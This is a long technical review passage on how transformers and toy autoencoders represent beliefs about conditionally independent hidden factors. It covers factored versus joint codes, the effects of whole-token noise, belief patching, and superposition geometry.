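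Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, prove that longer chains and branching networks also qualify. They build these networks from transducers, which are hidden Markov models that also take inputs. They show that if transducers pass their visible outputs to one another without loops, the combined system's matrix is a tensor product with one factor per transducer. They also prove that combining the smallest predictor of each part gives the smallest predictor of the whole.

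They then give a method for finding the parts of a process that isn't already divided. It looks for the smallest group of variables that could be the output of a transducer driven by all the others, splits that group off and repeats. If the group's hidden states are known, the method tests it by measuring how much information the past adds about the group's future once its present state and future inputs are known. This quantity is zero for a valid transducer. If the hidden states are unknown, a second test checks whether the group's past outputs add any information about its future inputs beyond what past inputs provide.

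The running example is a Mars rover. Its camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation forms its own module. Battery charge and temperature share a module because the heater drains the battery and cold makes the battery less efficient.

This method would be hard to apply to language. The tests require probabilities over long histories, and different runs can produce different splits. The tests also start from variables that are already separate, such as a camera image and a voltage, but a language model receives a single stream of tokens.

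*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to loops in which two agents respond to each other's outputs. If the observer sees both agents' outputs and the starting beliefs are independent, the joint belief again remains a product state. For two agents with three memory states each, one of which chooses among three actions, the joint code has 26 dimensions and the factored code has 10. The factored code needs more than the 4 dimensions for the memory states alone because one agent's latest action counts as part of its state.

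They also prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as such a loop, so the existence of a factored description is not evidence of useful structure. Factoring saves dimensions only if the parts are small, and in some descriptions one part may have to store the entire past.

### Noise that replaces whole tokens

In all these cases, the token must determine what each factor contributed. To violate this requirement, Shai and colleagues pass the tokens through a noisy channel. With probability ε, the channel replaces each token with a different one chosen at random.

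Take the two independent copies again and let ε be 1/4. Without noise, an A would mean that both copies had emitted a 0 and were now in state 1. With noise, the A might instead be a garbled B, C or D. Its matrix becomes a weighted sum,

(3/4)T⁽ᴬ⁾ + (1/12)(T⁽ᴮ⁾ + T⁽ᶜ⁾ + T⁽ᴰ⁾).

Each term is a tensor product, but their sum is not. From a uniform start, the belief after seeing an A is [1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6], which is not a product state because 1/2 × 1/6 differs from 1/6 × 1/6.

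The correlation comes from uncertainty about the channel. If the observer learns that the second copy is in state 2, they can infer that the A was garbled, so it is no longer evidence that the first copy is in state 1. The probability that the first copy is in state 1 then falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

A factored code keeps only the separate beliefs, which are [2/3, 1/3] for each copy. Multiplying them gives [4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9]. The factored code cannot distinguish between the many joint beliefs that lead to the same two separate beliefs.

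Total correlation measures this loss. It is the relative entropy from the joint belief to the product of the separate beliefs:

C = Σ P(s₁, s₂) log₂ [P(s₁, s₂) / (P(s₁)P(s₂))],

where the sum runs over all joint states. It is zero exactly for product states, and with two factors it equals their mutual information. No other product state is closer to the joint belief by this measure. In the example, C is 0.044 bits.

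Ignoring the correlation makes next-token prediction only slightly worse. The joint belief gives the next tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.111, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.556, while the product belief gives 0.102, 0.176, 0.176 and 0.546. Using the product belief increases the average loss on the next token by 0.0014 bits, about a thirtieth of the total correlation. Training on next-token loss may therefore put little pressure on a network to represent a correlation of this size.

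Discarding the correlations between factors once can increase the expected prediction loss, summed over the entire future, by at most the total correlation, because tokens can't carry more information about the hidden states than the states contain. But a network that keeps only separate beliefs about the factors discards new correlations after every token, so these losses can add up over a long sequence.

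Noise doesn't always have this effect. If the channel garbled each copy's output independently before combining the outputs into a token, the observer could average over the possible errors one factor at a time. The matrices would remain tensor products, so the factored code would lose nothing.

Missing tokens cause the same problem as the noisy channel and can make the best representation larger. Ehrlich and colleagues built pairs of agents for which an observer of both outputs needs an 8-dimensional factored belief. When they hid either agent's output, the observer needed about 22 dimensions. Transformers trained on the incomplete data also used more dimensions than those trained on the full data.

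### Why the output layer may favour factoring

The theorem concerns beliefs, but a language model has to turn its final residual vector into a prediction. It computes a logit for each token as a linear function of the normalised vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. A correct logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens.

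For a conditionally independent process in a product state, the probability of token x is a product with one term per factor. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

log P(x) = Σ log(ηₙTₙ⁽ˣ⁾**1**ₙ),

where **1**ₙ is a column of ones for factor n. Each term depends on the belief about a single factor.

After the D in the noiseless example, each copy emits a 0 next with probability 1/3 and a 1 with probability 2/3. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1.58 and −0.58. Adding one logarithm from each copy gives −3.17 for A, −2.17 for B and C, and −1.17 for D. These are the logarithms of the correct probabilities, 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9.

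The saving in dimensions grows with the vocabulary. In Shai and colleagues' independent-factor data, each of 432 tokens combines one output from each of five factors, three with three possible outputs and two with four. Arbitrary predictions over these tokens would need logits that vary in 431 dimensions. With independent factors, 17 per-factor terms determine all the logits, which vary in at most 12 dimensions after one shared constant per factor is removed. A joint code would also carry products of the separate beliefs, which the output layer does not need. This could lead training to favor the factored code in the last layer even when there is plenty of width.

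One gap in the argument is that the logarithm of a factor's probability is not a linear function of the belief about that factor, so earlier layers have to convert one to the other. Balcells and colleagues found signs of this conversion in large models, where linear probes could read both beliefs and log-probabilities from the residual stream. In most cases, changing the belief after roughly the first third of the layers also changed the log-probabilities that probes read in later layers. Their data came from single processes without separate factors, so it is still unclear whether models convert each factor separately.

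Linearly independent subspaces are enough for a linear readout to produce a separate term for each factor, so the subspaces don't have to be orthogonal. With whole-token noise, a token's probability is a sum of products, so its logarithm no longer splits into one term per factor.

Language models provide some indirect evidence. A model's logits can be arranged in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. If the factors are independent, this table is the sum of one table per factor, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most the sum of theirs. In the corresponding table of probabilities, the ranks multiply. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that such tables from modern models have approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes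 much more structure in logits than in raw probabilities. Additive factors would produce this pattern, but so could many other structures.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorem shows that a factored code is sufficient for perfect prediction under certain conditions. A joint code predicts equally well if the network is wide enough, so only experiments on trained networks can show which code training produces. A process may also have several factored descriptions, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer would tend to learn. The theorem also doesn't cover mixtures, in which a hidden switch determines which of several sources produces the text.

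The theory also doesn't cover residual streams with fewer than Σ(dₙ − 1) dimensions. Some processes could still fit, because their beliefs occupy only part of the available space. Otherwise a network has to drop some factors, represent them less precisely or let their subspaces overlap, and the theorem gives no way to predict which. Shai and colleagues expect limited width to push large models strongly towards factoring. Their reason is that the factored code is much smaller than the joint one, which doesn't help if the factored code is also too large to fit.

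The experiments are the least favourable case for superposition because every factor contributes to every token, so all the beliefs keep changing and the network needs all of them at once.

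## Transformers trained on data with five hidden factors

A wide enough transformer could predict a factored process perfectly with either code. In work presented at ICML, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to find out which code they learn. Their factored world hypothesis predicts that next-token training would give each conditionally independent factor its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Each subspace would have one dimension fewer than the number of entries in the factor's predictive vector. They tested the hypothesis on synthetic data, for which they could compute the correct belief about every factor after every token.

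### Five factors in 432 tokens

Three of the factors are copies of Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states formed a fractal in the 2024 experiments. At each step, Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. A single output is weak evidence of the state. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees a 0 should give state 0 a probability of only 0.6.

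The other two factors are Bloch Walks, which have four outputs each. A single quantum bit can generate a Bloch Walk, but no finite hidden Markov model can. The predictive vector of a Bloch Walk amounts to a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1. With the settings in these experiments, the four outputs have probabilities 0.25 + 0.15u, 0.25 − 0.15u, 0.25 + 0.15v and 0.25 − 0.15v. At the centre of the disc, where all four are equally likely, seeing the first output moves the point to u = 0.6 and raises the probability of that output at the next step to 0.34.

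Beliefs about each factor vary in two dimensions, so the factored code needs ten dimensions and the joint code needs 242. At every step, the five factors' outputs combine into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, numbered from 0 to 431. For example, the outputs 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 make token 92, and the outputs 0, 1, 1, 3 and 0 make token 93. These tokens share three of their five outputs, but the transformer receives them as unrelated labels.

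The main network had four layers, three attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 120. Shai and colleagues trained it with the Adam optimiser in batches of 25,000, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They also tried one to four layers, one to four heads and widths from 48 to 480. They measured mostly the residual stream after the last layer, just before the final normalisation.

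### Regression and explained variance

In the simplest measurement, the researchers recorded the residual stream at every position of many sequences and used regression to fit one linear map from these activations to the predictive vectors of all five factors. The map reproduced all five belief geometries closely, and its error fell together with the training loss.

This result does not distinguish a factored code from a joint one. A linear map can also recover the belief about each factor from the joint belief, so a network with a joint code would pass the same test.

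Principal component analysis distinguishes the factored code from the joint code better. It finds perpendicular directions in the activations and ranks them by how much variance each one explains. The effective dimension is the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. The factored code is predicted to have an effective dimension of 10. The joint code would have an effective dimension of about 136, rather than its full 242, because its variance is spread unevenly.

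Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions. Early in training the number dropped below 10, then rose and settled at 11. For roughly the first thousand steps, the loss and the number of dimensions fell together. Further training slowly reduced the loss and the regression error but hardly changed the number of dimensions. Longer contexts made no meaningful difference.

However, a network of width 120 couldn't have reached 136 dimensions, so the main experiment is weak evidence about which code a transformer learns when both would fit. The wide networks are better evidence, because a width of 480 is almost twice what the joint code needs and the transformer still learned the factored code.

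A low dimension count is also least surprising at the last layer. The log-probabilities of independent factors add, so the correct logits vary in at most 12 dimensions, two of which, one for each Bloch Walk, carry little variance. An effective dimension of 11 fits this count about as well as it fits the 10 dimensions of the beliefs. Still, the residual stream is a running sum, so any products of beliefs that earlier layers had written into it would remain unless a later layer cancelled them.

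The embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of each token, had about 12 non-negligible singular values after 500,000 training steps, so the 432 vectors lay almost entirely in 12 dimensions. Twelve is the expected number if each token's vector is a sum of five vectors, one for each factor's output. A factor with three outputs needs two dimensions, because its vectors form a triangle, and a factor with four needs three, because its vectors form a tetrahedron. Successive pairs of principal components grouped the tokens by the outputs of different factors. The untrained matrix had no such structure, so training had split the 432 arbitrary labels into their five parts in the embedding itself, before the first layer.

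### Isolating one factor at a time

Shai and colleagues found the subspace of a single factor with a procedure they call vary-one analysis. For the first Mess3 factor, they fixed a sequence of outputs for each of the other four factors and generated many different sequences for the first. They ran the combined tokens through the network and subtracted the average activation, which removed the fixed factors' contribution and left only the variation due to the first. They repeated this with many other fixed sequences, pooled the results and took the leading principal components as the factor's subspace.

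Pooling makes the result depend on whether the code is joint or factored. In a joint code, the belief about the first factor is multiplied by the beliefs about the others, so the plane in which the first factor varies changes with the fixed sequences. The pooled variation could then span up to 162 dimensions, two for the first factor times 81 for the combined beliefs about the other four. In a factored code, the pooled variation spans only two dimensions because the plane does not change.

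The trained network was close to the factored case. Two components dominated for every factor, and a regression using only those two recovered most of the geometry of the beliefs about that factor. The two Bloch Walks were slightly more spread out, and each needed four dimensions to reach 95% of the variance. The effective dimensions of the five factors added up to 14, while the pooled data needed 12. Before training, each factor alone used about as many dimensions as all five together.

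Shai and colleagues take the small difference between 14 and 12 as a sign of approximate orthogonality. They reason from the formula

dim(A + B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A ∩ B),

where A + B is the space that two subspaces span together and A ∩ B is what they share. They treat a shared dimension of zero as equivalent to orthogonality, but it only means that the subspaces are linearly independent. Two lines 10 degrees apart also share nothing except the origin.

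Counting effective dimensions helps only a little. Suppose two factors vary equally along two lines that are 30 degrees apart. The first principal component of the pooled data explains 93% of the variance, so the effective dimension is still two, even though the lines have an overlap score of 0.75.

The comparison can also fail in the other direction, because the sum of the separate counts can exceed the pooled count even when the subspaces don't overlap. Suppose each Mess3 factor varies equally in two directions, while each Bloch Walk has 44% of its variance in each of two directions and 6% in each of two more. The separate counts are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4, which add up to 14. If all five factors have the same total variance and their subspaces are exactly orthogonal, the pooled data need only 10 dimensions, because the four weak directions hold just 4.8% of the total variance.

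The claim of orthogonality therefore rests on the subspace overlap score. Before training, the factors' subspaces overlapped substantially, regardless of how many components they included. Training sharply reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of factors, but only between the planes spanned by their first two components. The later components, which carry little variance, did not separate in this way.

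Scores far below 0.17, the chance level within a dozen dimensions, would show that the factors do not share those dimensions at random, but not that training favours right angles. If training placed five planes independently and at random in the full width of 120, the planes would hardly overlap, and together they would define the ten or so dimensions in use. Near-orthogonality arises almost by default in a wide network, so it would be much more informative at a width of 12.

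It is also uncertain whether more training would remove the remaining overlap. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on a single Mess3 process for 10 million steps each. The error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one run of 100 million steps, the error stopped falling sometime after the first 10 million, then rose and began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the Bayesian beliefs exactly, so training may pass close to the ideal representation and then converge to a slightly different one. If the angles between factors behave similarly, some overlap could be permanent even in a network with plenty of dimensions.

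### Factors in a chain

In a separate experiment, each factor's output selected the settings of the next factor. The first Mess3 factor always used the settings above. After it emitted a 0, the second factor used the same settings. After a 1, the second was more likely to stay in its state, with probability 0.78, and after a 2 it always left its state. The third Mess3 factor depended on the second in the same way, and the chain continued through the two Bloch Walks.

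These factors influence one another but remain conditionally independent, so the theory predicts no loss from factoring. The network's effective dimension fell to 10, and linear regression again recovered the beliefs about all five factors.

Vary-one analysis doesn't work for a chain, because changing one factor's outputs changes the behaviour of the factors after it. Shai and colleagues propose using the regression coefficients instead. These give directions for reading a factor, which can differ from the directions the network uses to write it. The chain experiment is therefore stronger evidence for factoring than for orthogonality.

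### Noise and the case for an inductive bias

When a factored code loses no information, a network may learn it just because it works. To test whether networks prefer factoring, Shai and colleagues applied the whole-token noise from the theory to the tokens generated by the independent factors, which makes the factored code lossy. They used eight noise levels: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

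The noise also makes the separate beliefs harder to update. Suppose half of all tokens are random, and a token arrives that the five factors together would have produced with three times the average probability. The odds are about three to one that the token is genuine, so the belief about each factor should move about three quarters of the way to where a genuine token would put it. If the token had a third of the average probability, each belief should move only a quarter of the way. A network that stores five separate beliefs therefore still has to combine all of them to decide how far to move each one.

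At every noise level, the effective dimension fell to about 10 within a few hundred steps. With noise up to 0.05, the spread of variance across dimensions stayed close to the noiseless case throughout training. With noise of 0.1 or more, the variance spread over more dimensions as training continued, and at the highest levels the final representation clearly differed from the factored one. Even then, its variance profile looked more like a factored code's than a joint code's.

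Shai and colleagues call the factored code a "representational attractor". They argue that a network with no bias towards a particular representation would use whichever one minimises the loss, whereas these networks learned the factored code first and moved away from it slowly. At high noise levels, the factored code omitted a substantial amount of predictive information, which the networks later learned to recover. They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that the data alone do not explain their tendency to learn factored codes.

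A general tendency of gradient descent could also explain the order of events. Starting from small weights, it tends to learn the directions that reduce the loss most before it learns finer ones, and mathematicians have worked out this behavior exactly for simple linear networks. In the noisy data, the separate beliefs are the coarse structure, and the correlations between factors are a correction to them. A network with no bias toward factoring would therefore learn the ten belief directions first and the correlations later. The drop below ten dimensions early in training fits this explanation, since it suggests that the network had learned only some of the belief directions by then.

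The output layer also favors a separate term for each factor early in training, because at low noise the logarithm of a token's probability is still nearly a sum of one term per factor. However, because effective dimension is measured at a threshold of 95% of the variance, a network could already represent some correlations in directions that together hold less than 5% of the variance and still have an effective dimension of 10.

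To help distinguish these explanations, one could train a transformer on data where the correlations between factors matter more for prediction than the separate beliefs do. The network should represent the correlations first if gradient descent simply learns large effects first, but the separate beliefs first if it is biased towards factoring.

Initialisation seems to matter too. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, report that low-dimensional belief representations emerge most cleanly when the initial weights are small. If the tendency to learn these representations depends on the scale of the initial weights, it comes from the training procedure at least as much as from the architecture.

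Results from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, are weaker. Shai and colleagues trained two-layer recurrent networks on the noiseless five-factor data. A plain network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, like the transformers, but one of width 64 needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, spread its variance over more dimensions even at width 32. A plain network of width 256 had room for the joint code but still ended up much closer to the factored one.

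All of these networks use a softmax to turn their final vector into probabilities, so the additive-logits explanation applies to them too and may account for what they have in common. It does not explain why transformers compress more sharply, and Shai and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from the architecture or from how training proceeds.

### Changing one belief

Shai and colleagues report no intervention to test whether their networks use the beliefs that regression recovers. Ehrlich and colleagues report such a test for a transformer trained on data from two agents that respond to each other's outputs.

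One agent was based on Mess3 and the other on a family of processes called fractal2. After 50,000 training steps, a linear probe of the last layer recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then used a method they call belief patching. They computed the belief about one agent that a different token sequence would have produced, and wrote it into that agent's subspace without changing the belief about the other. If the network uses the two beliefs separately, its next-token probabilities should match the Bayesian prediction for the new pair of beliefs.

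Patching closed about 98% of the gap, measured by relative entropy, between no effect and a perfect match with the predictions expected from the new belief. When the researchers mixed the old and new beliefs instead of replacing one with the other, the predictions fell in between. This suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on a belief rather than merely memorising separate cases. Patching did not work well for every process they tried.

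For the processes where it worked, the experiment shows that the beliefs affect predictions and that one belief can be changed without disturbing the other much. It does not show that their subspaces are orthogonal, because later weights can read each belief separately as long as the subspaces are linearly independent.

### The authors' view of superposition

Shai and colleagues reject the assumption that all concepts would be orthogonal given enough dimensions. Their own networks had more than a hundred spare dimensions, and whole factors did become nearly orthogonal, much as the assumption predicts for independent features. But within a factor, the network kept thousands of different contexts in one plane, where they cannot all be orthogonal.

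How serious the objection is depends on what counts as a concept. If the concepts are the three hidden states of a Mess3 factor, there is little conflict. The tips of three orthogonal vectors of equal length form an equilateral triangle, and so do the tips of three equal-length vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. Apart from scale, the two triangles differ only by a constant shift, which subtracting the mean activation removes. If every possible belief is a concept, the objection holds, but then no finite network could make all concepts orthogonal. The disagreement is more about whether single directions are the right units than about how much room is available.

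Ray and colleagues develop this view for data from several sources, a case that the theorem on conditional independence doesn't cover. Each of their training sequences came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes used the same three symbols, so no single token revealed which one was active.

A predictor has to infer which source is active as well as that source's hidden state. The theory assigns each source its own block of coordinates, which holds the belief about that source's states multiplied by the probability that the source is active. As evidence for one source builds up, the triangle of beliefs in its block grows and the other triangle shrinks towards a point. The two sources have three states each, and the six probabilities add up to one, so the full geometry has five dimensions. A linear map recovered this geometry from the trained transformer with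 an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained one.

Ray and colleagues describe such representations as "sparse dense subspaces". Eventually only a few sources carry weight in any one context, but each active source uses many dimensions. They expect a source made of several factors to have a factored code within its own subspace.

This picture allows superposition between sources, although the experiment did not require it. The blocks' dimensions add up, so with enough sources the total would exceed any fixed width. Once the active source is clear from the context, overlap with the other sources would cause little interference, because their vectors have shrunk almost to zero.

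Only one source produces each text, but the first few tokens may not identify it, so the predictor gives weight to several blocks at once. Two factors that never occur together in the data can therefore be in use at the same time inside the network. If only factors in use together need to be orthogonal, sources whose texts begin alike may need separate dimensions even though they are mutually exclusive.

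### No shortage of width

Every network in the five-factor experiments had more than enough dimensions for the factored code. The narrowest transformer had 48 dimensions and the narrowest recurrent network had 32, while the beliefs need 10 and the output probabilities at most 12. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when a network has too few dimensions to give each factor its own subspace.

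Adding factors would be an impractical way to create a shortage of dimensions, because every factor contributes an output to every token and the vocabulary therefore grows exponentially with the number of factors. Filling a width of 120 with 60 Mess3 factors would require 3⁶⁰ tokens, or about 4 × 10²⁸. This growth also limits how closely the design can resemble language. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, enough for at most 15 factors that each add an independent two-way choice to every token. If text has many more factors than that, most of them can't all affect every token in this way.

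Reducing the width is easier. At a width of 8, a transformer could keep four factors in exactly orthogonal planes and drop the fifth. It could also keep all five in evenly spread planes with an overlap of at least 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for random planes, or store one dimension of some factors and two of others. Vary-one analysis could distinguish these outcomes, and training transformers at a series of widths from 12 down to 4 would show whether the network loses factors or orthogonality first.

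Most related experiments have varied something other than the width of the residual stream. Farrugia-Roberts varied the length of training and left the number of embedding dimensions to future work, and Levinson (2026) used a similar toy transformer to validate a method for finding belief subspaces. Ehrlich and colleagues, whose work is closer to this question, report that the dimension of the representation grows linearly with the number of agents, which exponentially reduces the width needed for effective prediction. How the factors divide a narrower stream is a separate question.

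Even a narrow model might show little superposition in the five-factor experiment. If the ten belief dimensions vary independently and equally, a linear decoder working from eight dimensions loses at least 20% of the variance. Dropping one factor and spreading all five evenly across the eight dimensions both lose exactly 20%, so sharing dimensions doesn't reduce the squared error. The next-token loss could favour either arrangement, for example if one factor is more useful for prediction than the rest. A threshold can't filter out the interference from sharing, because all five factors are active at every token. Sharing starts to help when most factors are inactive most of the time.

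## Small networks trained on features that are rarely active together

Most of the evidence on how networks share dimensions among usually inactive features comes from autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder doesn't predict a sequence or update beliefs, but its designer can choose the number of features, the number of dimensions that hold them and how often any two features occur together. Transformers trained on text from several alternative sources are closer to the factored setting.

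### An autoencoder with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the design that most later work uses. The input is a list x of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. W is used both to write the features and to read them. b holds an adjustable offset, or bias, for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, with the error on feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

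How a trained network stores five features of unequal importance in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

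The loss explains this order. If features are very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. When that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second is the cost of interference. A negative dot product costs nothing here, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. Opposite pairs therefore come first.

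In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature produces false readings for its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove these false readings. If every vector has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, the network outputs zero for the neighbours and reproduces a feature value of 1 exactly, but it turns a value of 0.5 into 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

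### Small shapes at right angles

To see what happens on a larger scale, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1. A feature that shares a line with one opposite partner scores 1/2.

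As they varied the sparsity, the scores did not spread out evenly between 0 and 1. They clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Larger arrangements split into these shapes. Five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, made up of a triangle and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. The measured scores were 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair, rather than 3/5 for all five. Mathematicians call such a combination of shapes in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions are often tegum products of one-, two- or three-dimensional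 shapes.

So these networks combine orthogonality and superposition. Features in different groups do not interfere, while features in the same group overlap heavily. The average overlap can be the same in this arrangement as in one where the features are spread out evenly. For example, 60 features in 30 dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/59 whether they form 30 mutually perpendicular pairs or spread out perfectly evenly. The pairs produce an error only when both partners are active, whereas in the even arrangement every active feature slightly disturbs all the readings. Elhage and colleagues suspect that training favours separate groups because interference from many features at once is especially harmful.

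These groups are not factors. All 400 features are independent and interchangeable, so nothing in the data determines which of them are paired. A factor's subspace holds alternatives whose probabilities add up to one, such as the three states of a Mess3 process, so a linear decoder can read them exactly even though their directions overlap. A pair in the autoencoder holds two unrelated features, and when both are active, the decoder loses part of both values. These networks make arbitrary groups orthogonal and place independent features in the same subspace. Under the factored account, independent factors do not share a subspace.

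Elhage and colleagues found the shapes almost too elegant to be true and thought they were partly peculiar to the toy model. Differences between features also distort the shapes. Making one of five features in a plane about 2.5 times rarer than the others replaced the pentagon with two pairs of features, each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left the rare feature with no direction. Gradient descent did not move easily between such solutions, so the researchers trained each of these small networks several times and kept the best.

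### Features that exclude each other and features that come together

The grouping stops being arbitrary once the features are related. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on two sets of two features, with at most one feature in each set active at a time. The network represented the two features in each set as opposite directions on one line, and the two lines were perpendicular.

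This arrangement is a small factored code. Each set acts as a variable with three possibilities (the first feature, the second or neither). The two variables are independent, and each has its own orthogonal subspace. But two orthogonal lines fit exactly in two dimensions, so the experiment did not force the variables to share a subspace. It shows only which features share a line when some have to.

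In the opposite case, all the features in a set were active on the same inputs, although each took its own random value. With two sets of two features in a plane, the members of each set were perpendicular. With three sets of two, there wasn't room for every set to be perpendicular, and the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each set next to each other.

A larger network represented two sets of ten linked features in ten dimensions. Within each set, the ten directions were nearly orthogonal to one another, so each set spans the whole space. Their subspaces therefore have an overlap of 1, the highest possible. Elhage and colleagues call the result a local almost-orthogonal basis and suggest that one might treat the features active in a given kind of input as if there were no superposition.

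This is the clearest small example of orthogonality only among features that are active together. Features that occur together get separate dimensions, while two independent sets that are rarely active together share all of them. The network then needs a way to tell which set is present, and it can use the sign. If the first set points along the positive axes and the second along the negative ones, an input from the first set gives negative readings for every feature of the second, and the ReLU removes them. In a smaller case, with two sets of three linked features in three dimensions, training often produced this arrangement. The six directions formed the corners of an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite corners.

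The trick depends on feature values that are never negative. It also fails when both sets are active, since their values then partly cancel.

Linked features merge when they are active too often. Networks trained on three linked pairs kept all six features when each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapsed into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, which preserves the sum of the two features but not their difference. Above about 25%, all three pairs had collapsed. From about 50%, the solution resembled principal component analysis.

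### Correlated words

In the experiments above, linked features switch on together, but the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other, so the network has two separate numbers to store and does best with two dimensions. Words in real text are correlated in a different way. If one feature largely predicts the other, the network has less to store and can represent them in similar directions.

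Prieto and colleagues studied such correlations by training the same kind of autoencoder on word lists. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines. This gave about 1.6 million training examples with known features and realistic correlations.

The first, synthetic version of the experiment used 12 features that stand for the months. Each example corresponded to a point on a circle, and each month was active with a probability that depended on its distance from that point. In fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, as a purely linear autoencoder does. In six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own orthogonal direction. With the same data, the network's width alone determined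 whether the overlap between features was helpful, had to be filtered by the ReLU, or was absent.

The 1,000-dimensional network trained on Wikipedia also placed the month words in a circle. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Correlated words also helped reconstruct one another. The R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5 in real passages but near zero when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The network had mostly stored the topic, and a negative bias kept it from outputting "Beatles" every time the topic came up.

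How the network handles a word depends on how common the word is. Using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in a network with 800 dimensions, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. As they widened the network, the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, but those for the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

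Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, favours overlap that follows the correlations between features. Filtering interference requires every represented feature to have a vector of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Projecting the features onto their m main directions of variation requires a total of only m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are roughly 10,000 for filtering and 200 for projection. Networks with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning. The groups faded at 800 dimensions, and adding weight decay brought them back.

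Prieto and colleagues got similar results when they trained a two-layer transformer to list all the words that had appeared so far in a text. Its 768-dimensional residual stream showed clusters of related words and a circle of months. This is evidence that the effect is not limited to autoencoders, although listing earlier words is much closer to an autoencoder's task than to next-token prediction.

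None of this shows whether independent topics get orthogonal subspaces. The clusters come from a plotting method that shows which words are close to each other but does not preserve the angles between distant groups. A direct test would have to measure the overlap between the subspaces of two topics that occur independently and compare it with the overlap expected by chance.

Geometry can also arise without any correlation in the data. In the same paper, a small network was trained to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode these coordinates left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% originally, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The paper calls such quantities value-coding features. The network computes with these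 numbers, so they form a map whether or not the cities ever occur together. Beliefs about a factor are also numbers that a network computes with, so their triangles and discs need not depend on co-occurrence.

### Dropping features instead of sharing

A network that is too narrow can also leave features out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this in a much larger version of the original autoencoder, with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on average. They varied the width and counted the features whose vectors had a length clearly above zero.

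In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, even though they were all statistically identical. The vectors in one group had nearly equal lengths, and those in the other had lengths close to zero. As the network's width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. The network always represented more features than it had dimensions, so superposition occurred both before and after this point.

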